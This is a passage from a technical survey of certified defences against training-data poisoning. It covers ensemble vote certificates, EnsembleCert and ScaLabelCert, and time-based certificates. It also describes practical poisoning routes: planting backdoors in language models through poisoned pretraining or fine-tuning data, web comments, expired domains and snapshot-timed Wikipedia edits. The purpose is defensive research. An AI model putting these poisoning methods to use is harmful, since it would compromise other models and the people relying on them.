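The defender has to prove the minimum number of training points an attacker must change to flip a model's vote. For any kind of model, Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest retraining it without each training point in turn. If the prediction never changes, an attacker must delete at least two points to change it. This takes 1,001 training runs for a part with 1,000 points, and proving a minimum of three would take 500,501. The method covers only deletions. Even so, using minimums of only one or two points was enough to improve on ensembles that assume one point can change any model's vote, on the Spambase emails at the two largest ensemble sizes they tried.

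Nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the labels of the most similar training points, are much easier to analyse. An inserted or deleted point can replace only one neighbour, so the defender can calculate from the neighbours' labels how many changes would flip a prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that splitting the data does harm for these models. Suppose an attacker needs 100 changes to flip the prediction of one model trained on all the data. If the defender splits the data among 25 models and reduces the number of neighbours in proportion, flipping each model takes about four changes. The attacker needs to flip only 13 models, which takes about 52 changes. Splitting roughly halves the number of changes needed because a majority of the models holds only about half of the data.

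In the experiments, the ensembles had higher certified accuracy against small attacks than the nearest-neighbour model, which doesn't split the training data. This was true on all six data sets, by a factor of up to 3.5. But on a weather data set, the largest attack that the nearest-neighbour model could withstand was five times the largest for the best ensemble.

### EnsembleCert

In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues published EnsembleCert, which calculates certificates using all the base models. For each model and each class, it takes the smallest number of label flips in that model's part of the training data that would turn its vote to that class. It then searches for the attack that changes the ensemble's vote with the fewest flips in total. In this made-up example, five models vote on an image and "cat" wins ties.

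| Model | Current vote | Flips to turn it to "dog" | Flips to turn it to "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | cat | 40 | 70 |
| 3 | cat | 50 | 80 |
| 4 | dog | 0 | 60 |
| 5 | bird | 15 | 0 |

"Cat" leads "dog" by 3 votes to 1, so the attacker has to make up three votes to put "dog" ahead. Turning model 1 to "dog" makes up two, because "cat" loses a vote and "dog" gains one. Turning model 5 to "dog" makes up the third. The total is 30 + 15 = 45 flips, compared with 70 for turning the two "cat" models that need the fewest flips. Putting "bird" ahead of "cat" takes at least 50 flips, so the certificate is 44, compared with 1 for the standard certificate.

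Finding the smallest successful attack is a multiple-choice knapsack problem. For each model, the attacker picks one of a few options, which differ in how many poisoned points they need and how many votes they close the gap by, and tries to reach the target with as few points as possible. Checking every combination would take too long for large ensembles. Mohgaonkar and colleagues simplify the problem by requiring the rival class to overtake only the original winner, not every other class. If a third class comes out ahead instead, the prediction has still changed, and the search for that class will find an attack that needs no more points. With this simplification, the time needed for each rival class grows with the square of the number of models.

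### Costs for very wide neural networks

EnsembleCert still needs to know how many poisoned points it takes to change each model's vote, which is hard to calculate for neural networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' second method, ScaLabelCert, calculates this number for infinitely wide networks. In theory, such a network makes the same predictions as a kernel method, a simpler kind of model that scores a test input by adding up the training labels, each weighted according to how its training input relates to the test input.

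In kernel regression, which corresponds to training the network on squared error, these weights depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, flipping a label therefore subtracts twice its contribution from the score. Suppose five labels contribute 9, 6, 4, 3 and −2, for a score of 20. Flipping the label that contributes 9 lowers the score to 2, and flipping the one that contributes 6 lowers it to −10, so changing the prediction takes two flips. An attacker always needs the fewest flips by starting with the largest contributions.

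The other version uses a support vector machine, whose weights normally depend on the labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that the weights no longer depend on the labels when the penalty for training errors is small enough, so the same calculation works.

With more than two classes, ScaLabelCert gives the exact certificate for a single unsplit model. For an ensemble, finding the exact minimum amount of poisoning needed to make a model predict a particular class is NP-hard, so the method calculates a lower and an upper bound. Certificates based on the lower bounds are valid, and in the experiments they nearly always matched those based on the upper bounds.

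### More flips certified with fewer parts

Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested EnsembleCert with sorted parts, as in SS-DPA, and image features learned without labels. The table shows their kernel regression results. The regularisation strength, λ, controls how strongly training discourages the model from fitting its labels closely. The last column is k/2, the most any prediction could get under the unit-cost assumption.

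| Data set | λ | Parts (k) | Median certified label flips | Unit-cost maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 219 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1,000 | 173 | 500 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 12 | 356 | 6 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1,200 | 82 | 600 |

When CIFAR-10 is split into ten parts, each model has about 5,000 labels, and EnsembleCert's median certificate is more than 40 times the largest the standard formula can give. As the parts get smaller, the number of label flips needed to change a model's vote falls towards one, and EnsembleCert's certificates converge on the standard ones.

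The nearest-neighbour argument explains only some of this decline. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that their kernel models are effectively weighted nearest-neighbour models, so splitting the training data should roughly halve the certificates. But most of that loss should already have happened by ten or twelve parts, so the fall from 356 to 82 on MNIST must have another cause. Perhaps strongly regularised models with only 50 labels each are less accurate and disagree more.

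Not splitting the data gave the largest certificates. A support vector machine trained on all of CIFAR-10 had non-trivial certified accuracy against 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training labels. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi could not certify any image against more than 500 flips. In telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, a single kernel regression model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble of such models, with ten parts, had dropped to zero.

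Ooi found a similar pattern in a student thesis at Imperial College London, *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, which tested small neural networks on an artificial two-dimensional data set. With an attack budget of 20 points and a training set of 50,000, predictions were certified over 93% of the input space for one model, 87% for five and 82% for ten. In a finer series of tests, certified accuracy fell until there were about 20 models, then rose, but it did not exceed the single model's until there were at least 65.

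The turning point makes sense because the attacker can poison every part when there are 20 or fewer, so the result depends on how well each model withstands a few poisoned points. With more parts, some must stay clean. By 65 parts, Ooi could prove an average robustness of only about one point per model, so nearly all the protection came from the vote.

Ooi also ran a test in which every model had 10,000 points, regardless of the number of models. The certified share was 75% with one model, 87% with five and 89% with ten. So extra models help when each is trained on additional data, and the harm comes from dividing a fixed amount. Some of that harm may come from the method used to prove how many poisoned points it takes to change a model's vote, which gives looser bounds when training uses smaller batches.

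### How far the results go

The best SS-DPA medians, 392 flips on CIFAR-10 and 645 on MNIST, are still higher than EnsembleCert's 219 and 356, even though Levine and Feizi used a stricter measure. They took the median over all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues included only correctly classified ones. Both CIFAR-10 experiments used the same pretrained feature extractor, so the classifiers trained on top of it probably account for most of the difference. EnsembleCert's results show that ten parts can be better than 1,000 for one kind of strongly regularised classifier, but not that ten parts are best for a defender who can choose any classifier.

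The trend also reverses when regularisation is weak. With λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median certificate grew almost in proportion to the number of parts. Weakly regularised models fit their labels closely, so a few flipped labels can change a model's vote even when its part is large, and the unit-cost assumption is nearly right. The reversal happened somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5 on CIFAR-10, and the threshold differs between data sets. With support vector machines, the CIFAR-10 median hardly changed with the number of parts until the standard certificate reached the same value.

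The best example of extreme splitting is Levine and Feizi's one-label models, on the same 1-versus-7 task where the unsplit kernel model did so well. Splitting reduced their accuracy only slightly because clustering had already separated the two digits. Each model uses only one label, so assuming that one poisoned point can change its vote does not underestimate its robustness.

ScaLabelCert is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network whose narrowest layer has w units, the output differs from the infinite network's by at most a term proportional to (ln w)/√w, with high probability. A certificate for the infinite network is therefore only approximate for the real one, whereas DPA's certificate holds for any deterministic model.

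Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried EnsembleCert with finite linear networks, using a method that tracks how far poisoned labels could move a model's parameters during training. They raised the number of flipped labels until the method could no longer guarantee the model's prediction, and treated that number as the flips an attacker would need to change the prediction to any other class. This substantially improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the calculations were so slow that they tested only a few parts.

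Calculating the certificates takes much longer than counting votes, even for infinitely wide networks. On CIFAR-10, it took an average of about 5 seconds per test image with 50 parts and just under 2 minutes with 500. For 10,000 test images, that is about 14 hours with 50 parts and nearly two weeks with 500.

These results cover only label flips, which is their most serious restriction. ScaLabelCert relies on weights that labels cannot affect, but in kernel regression an inserted image would change those weights. The shared feature extractor also requires trusted images. EnsembleCert's knapsack calculation could handle other attacks, given the costs. Mohgaonkar and colleagues suggest using it against attackers who slightly alter training images, but they know of no efficient way to calculate the costs for that attack.

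### Whether to use many small parts

Under the unit-cost assumption, a large certificate requires many parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* therefore recommends as many parts as the size of the training set allows. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead recommend a low to medium number when the base models are robust. The two recommendations are compatible because they depend on what the defender can prove about each model.

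If attackers can insert messages or images and the base models are ordinary neural networks, the defender usually has to assume that one poisoned point can change a model's vote. The defender can then raise the maximum certificate only by splitting the data into more parts, which works until the models become too inaccurate. If the inputs are trusted and only the labels might be poisoned, the defender should also try using a few large parts, or not splitting the data at all, with a strongly regularised classifier for which it is possible to calculate how many labels an attacker must change to alter a prediction.

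As with the hash key, the defender should compare values of k and λ on separate, trusted data, because tuning them on labels the attacker could have changed would invalidate either kind of certificate.

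## Attacks limited in time and the timestamps they depend on

A certificate that bounds the number of poisoned points, labels or suppliers is useful only if the defender can estimate how many an attacker can poison. That is often impossible on the open web, because someone who can post one poisoned page can usually write a script that posts thousands.

### Why a budget counted in points can fail

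A defender training a language model might use the 250 poisoned documents reported by Souly and colleagues as the attack budget. Their study, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also tested fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed, the same pattern as in pretraining.

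The number of poisoned examples needed depends, however, on what the attacker wants. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied fine-tuning data that makes a model reply in German to someone called Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect persisted at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, did not learn it from 750 poisoned examples and learned it only weakly from 1,500.

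Harder behaviours seem to need more. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models that operate a computer's command line, and planted a backdoor that makes them download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned only the first stage of training, on web text, and kept all later stages clean, which Souly and colleagues had not tested. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%, from a single training run. So 250 documents are enough for gibberish, while 2,500 barely plant a malicious command. (General damage is different again: Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that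 the loss of quality on clean text follows the poisoned share of the data.)

An attacker can probably reach that number, whatever it is. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment left on someone else's web page would end up in a language model's training data. The study found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived when the page was converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality text. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13%.

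At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set has to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skips them needs to post only about 6,300 comments, assuming the sites accept them.

Certifying against 250 poisoned documents with DPA requires at least 500 parts, even if all the models agree, and certifying against 2,500 requires at least 5,000. To go from 250 documents to 2,500, the attacker has to post about 57,000 more automated comments, while the defender has to train ten times as many models, each on a tenth of the data. Even if it takes about 250 documents to poison each model, an attacker who knows the hash could overturn a unanimous vote of 500 models with around 62,500 documents by poisoning half of them.

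*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported in January 2026 on a campaign that asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Its organisers promise "a practically endless stream of poisoned training data", which a limit on the number of poisoned samples would not cover.

### Birth date, earliness and duration

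*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes limiting the attacker's time instead. An attacker who can buy more accounts, pages and domains still cannot publish anything in the past.

They attach a timestamp t to every training point, so that a point consists of an input, a label and a birth date. The birth date is the time at which the point became available for collection. Time runs in whole units, such as days or months, and the defender chooses the unit. The poisoned points are all those that the attacker inserted or removed. If t_first and t_last are the earliest and latest birth dates among them, and t_end is the time when data collection ends, then

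earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

Suppose an attacker is active in months 20 to 22 and collection ends in month 24. The earliness is 24 − 20 + 1 = 5 and the duration is 22 − 20 + 1 = 3. Both formulas add 1 because they count whole months, including the first and the last.

Neither formula contains the number of poisoned points. The earliness and duration stay the same even if the attacker inserts a million documents in those three months or replaces everything that anyone else contributed, so a certificate for a duration of 3 has to hold in both cases.

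Here are some other attacks on the same 24 months of data:

| Months with poisoned points | Earliness | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 22 | 5 | 3 |
| 24 only | 1 | 1 |
| 3 only | 22 | 1 |
| 3 and 22 | 22 | 20 |
| 1 to 24 | 24 | 24 |

A limit on earliness suits a defender who trusts older data but worries about recent months. A limit on duration also covers short attacks that happened long ago. An attack's earliness grows as collection continues, so by month 30 the attack in months 20 to 22 has an earliness of 11, though its duration is still 3.

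The fourth row shows a weakness of the definition. The attacker poisoned only two months, but the duration includes all the clean months between them. One poisoned point left over from an earlier campaign is enough to make a short attack count as long.

Patient attackers are a bigger problem, because someone who needs 250 documents can post about ten a month for two years. That attack has a duration of 24 months, which is beyond any useful time limit. A budget counted in points protects better against this attacker, if it can be made large enough. Wang and Feizi note that a defender can combine the two kinds of budget. Poison Fountain has no limit on either points or time. If website owners began serving its data in January 2026, a training set that ends in December 2026 faces an attack with an earliness of 12 months, and only data from before the launch is safe from it.

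### What the attacker may do to birth dates

The defence assumes that the attacker cannot set birth dates directly, which Wang and Feizi call the partial reliability of birth dates. If an attack starts at time t₀ and ends at t₁, every point the attacker inserts or removes must have a birth date between t₀ and t₁.

An attacker active in months 20 to 22 can still choose which of those months to post in. They can also block a clean point and put it back later, for example by intercepting a customer's review in month 20 and submitting it in month 22. This counts as removing a point with birth date 20 and inserting one with birth date 22, and both dates are within the attack. If the attacker waits until month 25 to resubmit the review, the attack lasts until month 25.

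Removing old data, by contrast, can violate the assumption. If an attacker takes over an account in month 21 and deletes posts from month 3, the removed points have a birth date 18 months before the attack began. The defender can make the assumption hold by saving a copy of all data at the time of collection, so that later deletions from the website don't affect the training set. Downloading the data again for each new model removes this protection.

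### Backdated posts and edited pages

The simplest way to break the assumption is to falsify the dates. Blogging software commonly lets authors choose the date shown on a post, so an attacker could publish a thousand pages today and date them evenly over the past ten years. A defender who believes those dates would calculate the attack's duration as ten years instead of one day.

An edited page can have the same effect without anyone falsifying a date. If an attacker adds a comment in 2026 to a newspaper article published in 2015, the article's publication date is still correct, but the comment is eleven years newer. Graf and colleagues found that comments generally appear in the page's ordinary HTML, where a crawler collects them with the article, and that current filters mostly judge whole documents without separating the two.

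They suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating pages with new comments as riskier. In a defence based on time, the defender could also treat the changed page as a new training point with a new birth date, while keeping the old version under its original date. However, harmless changes would also create new points, so a popular article that gains a comment every month would be added to the training data every month, almost unchanged.

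### Expired domains

Many large image data sets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the images would cost too much or raise legal problems. Users download the images themselves, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of the domains on such a list will have expired by then. Anyone can buy an expired domain and serve any image they like from the old addresses.

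"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculates that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. That is some 40,000 images, far more than the attack needs. The experiment used a local copy of the data and replaced 1,000 images for each of ten target labels. These images had captions that mentioned the label and were hosted on domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. After training, the model mislabelled the picture chosen for the attack in 60% of cases.

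Downloading a data set as soon as it appears does not prevent the attack. The maintainers of COYO-700M spent nearly a year collecting it and released it on 30 August 2022. Carlini and colleagues checked it the same day and found that an attacker with $1,000 could already buy domains hosting 0.1% of its images, or roughly 750,000. They also bought several expired domains for each data set they studied and logged the requests, without returning any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack on two of the data sets and found none.

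Neither the dates on the list nor the date of download works as a timestamp here. Suppose the maintainers compiled the list in 2021, the attacker bought a domain in March 2026 and the defender downloads the images in June 2026. With the list's dates, the poisoned images are dated five years before the attack. With the download date, no poisoned image has a false date, but all 400 million images are dated June 2026. A defence that trains models on separate periods and lets them vote would then have only one period.

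### Edits just before a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, often within minutes. But people who train models on Wikipedia use snapshots, and a bad edit on a page when the snapshot program copies that page stays in the snapshot permanently.

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict this moment. At the time of their study, the English snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order and at a steady speed. An article therefore came up at about the same point in every snapshot:

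expected time = start of this snapshot + (time of copying in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

If the last snapshot started at midnight and reached an article at 7:30, and the next one starts at 2:00, the attacker should expect it to reach that article at about 9:30.

Most predictions were right to within 30 minutes. Allowing for uncertainty about when the earlier copy was made, Carlini and colleagues assumed that an attacker could get within an hour. About 32% of the edits that editors later undid had lasted more than an hour. The attacker has to edit before the article is copied, but late enough that editors don't undo the change first. With the best timing, they estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned. In 35 other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, partly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots.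 They made no edits to test this, and acknowledged that limits on editing speed and blocked addresses would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

This attack covers 6.5% of English Wikipedia, or several hundred thousand articles, but lasts only about a day. That makes it close to the ideal case for Wang and Feizi's approach, as long as the defender uses the right date. An article's creation date may be twenty years old, which would break the assumption that the poison arrives within a short period. But Wikipedia's servers record the time of every edit, and editors cannot change that record. If the defender dates each article by its latest edit, all the poison falls within a day or so.

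A defender who measures attack duration in months should still allow for a duration of two months, because a snapshot that starts on the 1st may include poisoned edits from the last hour of the previous month. If an attacker poisons every snapshot for half a year, the attack has a duration of six months, even if the attacker edits for only a few hours each time.

Carlini and colleagues also suggested two ways to make the attack harder. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. The researchers calculated that this would protect 89.5% of articles from a malicious edit timed for the snapshot, since editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Wikipedia could also delay releasing each snapshot and apply corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave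 a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute delay. Both measures work less well for articles that few people watch.

### Which date to use

Wang and Feizi name three possible sources for a birth date. A company can use the creation times its servers record for its users' data. Someone collecting data from other websites can use the upload dates those sites provide. Anyone who collects data continuously can use the date they first saw each point.

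A date's reliability depends mainly on who recorded it. A bank's log of its own transactions is reliable unless the attacker has broken into the bank's systems. An upload date on a large video site is reliable if the site's operator is honest and records changes. A date printed on a web page is only as reliable as whoever controls the page.

The first-seen date comes from the defender's own clock, so nobody else can backdate it. But it matters whether that date is when the defender first saw the address or the content.

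| Source of the date | Backdated post | Page edited later | Expired domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date printed on the page | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Upload date from an independent website | Holds | Holds if the website dates each edit | Usually unavailable |
| Date the defender first saw the address | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Date the defender first saw the content | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The option in the last row has drawbacks that the table does not show. A defender who started crawling this year has no old dates, so even a page from 2015 counts as new. The defender would have to keep crawling for 24 months to build up a usable history of that length.

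Crawlers also find pages late, which can increase an attack's measured duration but not its earliness. Suppose the attacker posts in months 20 to 22 and the crawler takes up to two months to find a page. The defender may then first see the poison in any month from 20 to 24, so the duration may be 5 months instead of 3. The earliness is still at most 5 months, because the delay can only make a date later. A defender who uses first-seen dates should therefore add the longest likely delay to any limit on duration, but doesn't need to adjust a limit on earliness.

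### What a fingerprint adds

To date content instead of addresses, the defender must be able to tell whether the content has changed. The surest way is to keep a full copy. Where that is too expensive or not allowed, the defender can store a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the content with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, and recalculate it on a later download. If the fingerprints match, the content is the same and can keep its old birth date. Otherwise, the defender can discard the content or give it today's date.

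Levine and Feizi's pixel sum would be useless as a fingerprint, because an attacker could easily make another image with the same sum. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. Each SHA-256 fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so fingerprints for the five billion images of LAION-5B would take up 160 gigabytes, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images themselves.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six data sets in the study added SHA-256 fingerprints. Carlini and colleagues also gave img2dataset, the most widely used download program, an option to check the fingerprints. Three newer data sets that they examined later had none.

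Strict checking throws away a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 images of Conceptual Captions 3M and downloaded them again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites had presumably resized or re-encoded most of the others. A perceptual hash, which changes little when an image changes little, would accept more of them, but attackers can design a poisoned image to match a given perceptual hash. With a defence based on time, the defender can put the 1.8 million changed images in the training data for 2023 instead of having to either trust or delete them.

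A fingerprint can show that content has not changed since the fingerprint was calculated, but not that the content was clean at that time. It therefore helps only against attacks that come later. For COYO-700M, fingerprints calculated on the day of release would have been too late for any domain that an attacker had bought during the year of collection.

The defender must also trust whoever stores the fingerprints and their dates, because a dishonest or hacked maintainer could replace both. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs, like those that record websites' security certificates, so that a maintainer cannot secretly give different users different data. If the log's entries are dated and nobody can rewrite them, a defender who began collecting only recently could also use the log to prove that an image is older than their own crawl.

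## Partitioning by collection time

Splitting the training data by a content hash gives no protection against a spammer who has only one week but can send any number of messages. With 50 parts, the spammer needs on average about 36 messages with random content to reach 26 parts, which is a majority, and about 225 to reach all 50. With 1,000 parts, reaching every part takes about 7,500 messages, which a script can still send easily. A spammer who knows Levine and Feizi's hash needs only one message per part.

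If the defender counts the attack budget in weeks, one unit of attack can change all k models. The defender then cannot certify even a unanimous vote against a single week of poisoning, and adding parts doesn't help, because the attacker can send more messages.

A rule that assigns each point by its birth date puts all of the week's poison in one part, or in two if the week crosses a boundary. The table gives the largest number of models each attack can change under each rule with 24 parts, where the birth-date rule uses one part per month.

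| Attack | Split by content hash | Split by month |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 points in one month | 24 | 1 |
| 8 points in one month | 8 | 1 |
| 8 points, one every three months | 8 | 8 |
| 10 points a month for 24 months | 24 | 24 |

By this measure, splitting by month is never worse than hashing into the same number of parts, as long as the birth dates are reliable. But each model then learns from a different month, and the world may have changed since the older ones were trained.

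### How temporal aggregation works

Temporal aggregation is Wang and Feizi's defence against time-limited attackers. The defender numbers the collection periods from 1 to T, the latest. At the end of each period, the defender trains one base model on the data from the last n periods, so model j learns from points with birth dates in periods j − n + 1 to j. To classify a new input after period T, the defender takes a plurality vote among the latest k models. When the next period ends, the defender trains one new model and drops the oldest from the vote.

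With n = 1, this is DPA with the calendar in place of the hash. With a larger n, the training sets overlap and a point can reach up to n models. For example, if n = 2 and k = 4, the vote after month 24 uses these models:

| Model | Training data from months |
|---|---|
| 21 | 20 and 21 |
| 22 | 21 and 22 |
| 23 | 22 and 23 |
| 24 | 23 and 24 |

Poison from month 22 affects models 22 and 23 but leaves the other two unchanged. As in DPA, this holds only if training is deterministic and no information leaks between models.

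The vote depends on data from the last k + n − 1 periods. With k = 24, that is 24 months for n = 1 and 35 months for n = 12. Older data, whether poisoned or clean, has no effect on the prediction.

### The earliness and duration guarantees

If an attack's earliness is t, all the poison is in the latest t periods. Each model is trained only on data from its own period or earlier, so the attack can change at most the latest t models, whatever n is.

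To find out whether a prediction survives, the defender assumes that all t of those models switch to the strongest rival. Let V(c) and V(c′) be the votes for the winner c and a rival c′ among the other k − t models, and let b(c′) be 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The prediction cannot change if, for every rival,

V(c) ≥ V(c′) + t + b(c′)

The earliness certificate is the largest t that meets this condition.

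An attack with a limited duration could have happened at any time. If the poison is in periods a to a + t − 1, the first model to learn from it is model a, and the last is model a + t + n − 2, whose training data begins with the final poisoned period. An attack with duration t can therefore change at most t + n − 1 models, and they are consecutive.

The defender doesn't know which run of models the attack affected, so the prediction has to survive the worst one. For every run of t + n − 1 consecutive models, the defender counts the votes U(c) and U(c′) outside the run and checks that

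U(c) ≥ U(c′) + (t + n − 1) + b(c′)

The duration certificate is the largest t for which every run passes.

Suppose all 24 models agree and the winner also wins ties. The vote can then withstand 12 changed models. The longest attacks it can withstand are as follows:

| Periods per model (n) | Limit on earliness | Limit on duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 7 |
| 12 | 12 | 1 |

With n = 13, a single poisoned month could change 13 models, so no duration certificate is possible. The earliness limit stays at 12 even if each model trains on all the data collected up to its own period, so a defender who worries only about recent attacks can use much more training data per model.

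A defender may also assume limits on both when an attack began and how long it lasted. If an attack began e periods before the end of collection and lasted d periods, it can change at most e or d + n − 1 models, whichever is smaller. With n = 6, a three-month attack can change up to eight models, but only four if it began in the last four months.

### Which models disagree

The two certificates can differ even with n = 1, because the earliness certificate depends on the ages of the models that disagree. Suppose 20 of the 24 models vote for the winner, the other four vote for the same rival, and ties go to the winner.

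If the four dissenters are the oldest models, an attack that began t months ago takes over t models that all voted for the winner, leaving the winner with 20 − t votes and the rival with 4 + t. The winner survives up to t = 8, where the vote is tied at 12.

If the four dissenting models are the newest, the attacker takes them over first and gains no votes, because they already vote for the rival. After t ≥ 4 months, the winner has 24 − t votes and the rival has t, so the certificate is now 12.

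The duration certificate is 8 in both cases. The attack may have happened at any time, so the defender has to allow for one that affects only models that voted for the winner. Twenty of those models are in a row, and changing the votes of nine would be enough to change the result. With n = 6, the duration certificate for the same vote falls to 3, and with n = 12 there isn't one.

The four newest models might disagree because someone has been poisoning the data for four months. The certificate covers this case because, like DPA's, it holds even when the training data is already poisoned.

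### Certificates that count months or points

With n = 1, the vote gives a stronger guarantee than the duration certificate suggests. An attack in months 3 and 22 has a duration of 20 but changes only two models. In the vote of 20 to 4, the prediction stays the same if an attacker poisons any eight months, however far apart, with any amount of poison in each.

The prediction therefore also survives any eight inserted or deleted points, since eight points can have at most eight different birth dates. This is DPA's ordinary certificate, and it needs no further calculation. It covers an attacker who works over a long period but uses very few points.

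Both extra guarantees weaken quickly as n grows, because every poisoned month or point can affect n models. Dividing half the margin by n gives a certificate of two points for n = 3 or 4, one for n = 5 to 8, and none for larger n.

The more detailed calculation that Wang and colleagues developed for overlapping training sets sometimes recovers part of this loss. Suppose n = 3 and every third model votes for the same rival, so the vote is 16 to 8. Dividing half the margin, 4, by 3 and rounding down gives a certificate of one point. But any three consecutive models include one that already votes for the rival, so a poisoned point can reduce the margin of 8 by only 4, not 6. Two points can at worst produce a tie, so the certificate is 2 if the winner wins ties.

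These guarantees are still small, at most 12 points with 24 models, whereas a hashed ensemble can have thousands of parts.

### A test on 71 months of news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation by simulating a service that collects data continuously and updates its model over time. The task was to predict which section of the news website HuffPost had published a headline. The data were 191,939 headlines in 41 categories over 71 months, and they used 91,329 of these for testing.

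The headlines come from Misra's (2022) *News Category Dataset*, compiled from HuffPost's archive, which records each article's publication date. Misra recommends using 2012 to 2017 to study change over time. HuffPost stopped maintaining an extensive archive in 2018, so the dataset has only about 10,000 headlines from the following four years.

Each base model was a linear classifier, which scores a category by a weighted sum of the headline's features. The features came from RoBERTa, a language model that Wang and Feizi treated as trusted and did not retrain, so only the classifier had to be trained on each period's headlines. A month has about 2,700 headlines on average, or 66 per category, far too few to train a language model from scratch.

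The undefended baseline classified 54.09% of the test headlines correctly. This is better than it sounds, because politics, the largest category, makes up only 17% of Misra's full collection, and many categories are hard to tell apart. The labels listed on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data sets and models, include both "PARENTING" and "PARENTS", as well as "ARTS", "ARTS & CULTURE" and "CULTURE & ARTS".

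With n = 1 and k = 24, a sizable share of predictions withstood attacks that began 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted 6 to 9 months. The maximum for both is 12 months. Within those periods, the attacker may insert any number of headlines and delete all the genuine ones, and no hashed ensemble can certify any prediction against such an attack.

The higher earliness figures are expected. With n = 1, the duration certificate has to cover attacks on the latest t months, among others, so it can never be larger than the earliness certificate. A few dissenting votes scattered at random over the 24 months are enough to make it smaller.

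An 11-month earliness certificate is hard to obtain because it assumes the attacker controls the 11 newest models, so at least 12 of the 13 oldest have to vote for the winner. Those 13 were all trained on headlines at least 11 months old. The defence can therefore give large certificates to headlines on lasting subjects, such as recipes or weddings, but not to news that only the latest models classify correctly. If only the six newest models can classify a story correctly, an attacker who has been active for six months controls every correct vote.

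### Longer training windows and changing topics

Increasing n improves accuracy in only some categories, even though it gives each model more examples. As n rose from 1 to 12, accuracy on "WORLD NEWS" fell from 59.00% to 25.56%, while accuracy on "TRAVEL" rose.

Misra found that HuffPost's prominent topics shifted from wellness, parenting and beauty in 2013 to politics, world news and entertainment in 2017. A model trained on the last 12 months learns partly from the older mix of topics. Travel headlines probably change less from year to year, so older examples remain useful.

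Some of the fall may be due more to changes in the labels than to changes in the news. The Hugging Face list includes "WORLD NEWS", "WORLDPOST" and "THE WORLDPOST" as separate categories. It gives no dates for them, but if HuffPost renamed the section, a model with a long training window would keep predicting the old name.

Suppose a section changes its name, publishes the same number of headlines every month, and each model votes for whichever name is more common in its training data. With n = 1 and k = 24, every model trained after the change votes for the new name, which wins a majority after a delay of 13 months. With n = 12 and the same k, a model votes for the new name only if at least seven of its 12 months use it. The first six models trained after the change still vote for the old name or are tied, so the delay grows to 19 months.

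A smaller k would shorten the delay. With 12 models and n = 1, the new name wins after seven months, but the vote can withstand at most six poisoned months instead of 12. This conflict is hard to avoid because the defence against recent poisoning relies on old models, which predate the attack but are also the most likely to be out of date.

The length of a period also matters. Weekly periods would divide the headlines into sets of about 620, or 15 per category. Twenty-four weekly models could withstand at most 12 weeks of poisoning, and withstanding a full year would take 104. To get a rough maximum for the number of models, a defender could divide the size of the data set by the number of examples that one model needs, a rule of thumb that Wang and Feizi suggest for hashed parts in their study of voting defences in practice.

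### Other data and the trusted encoder

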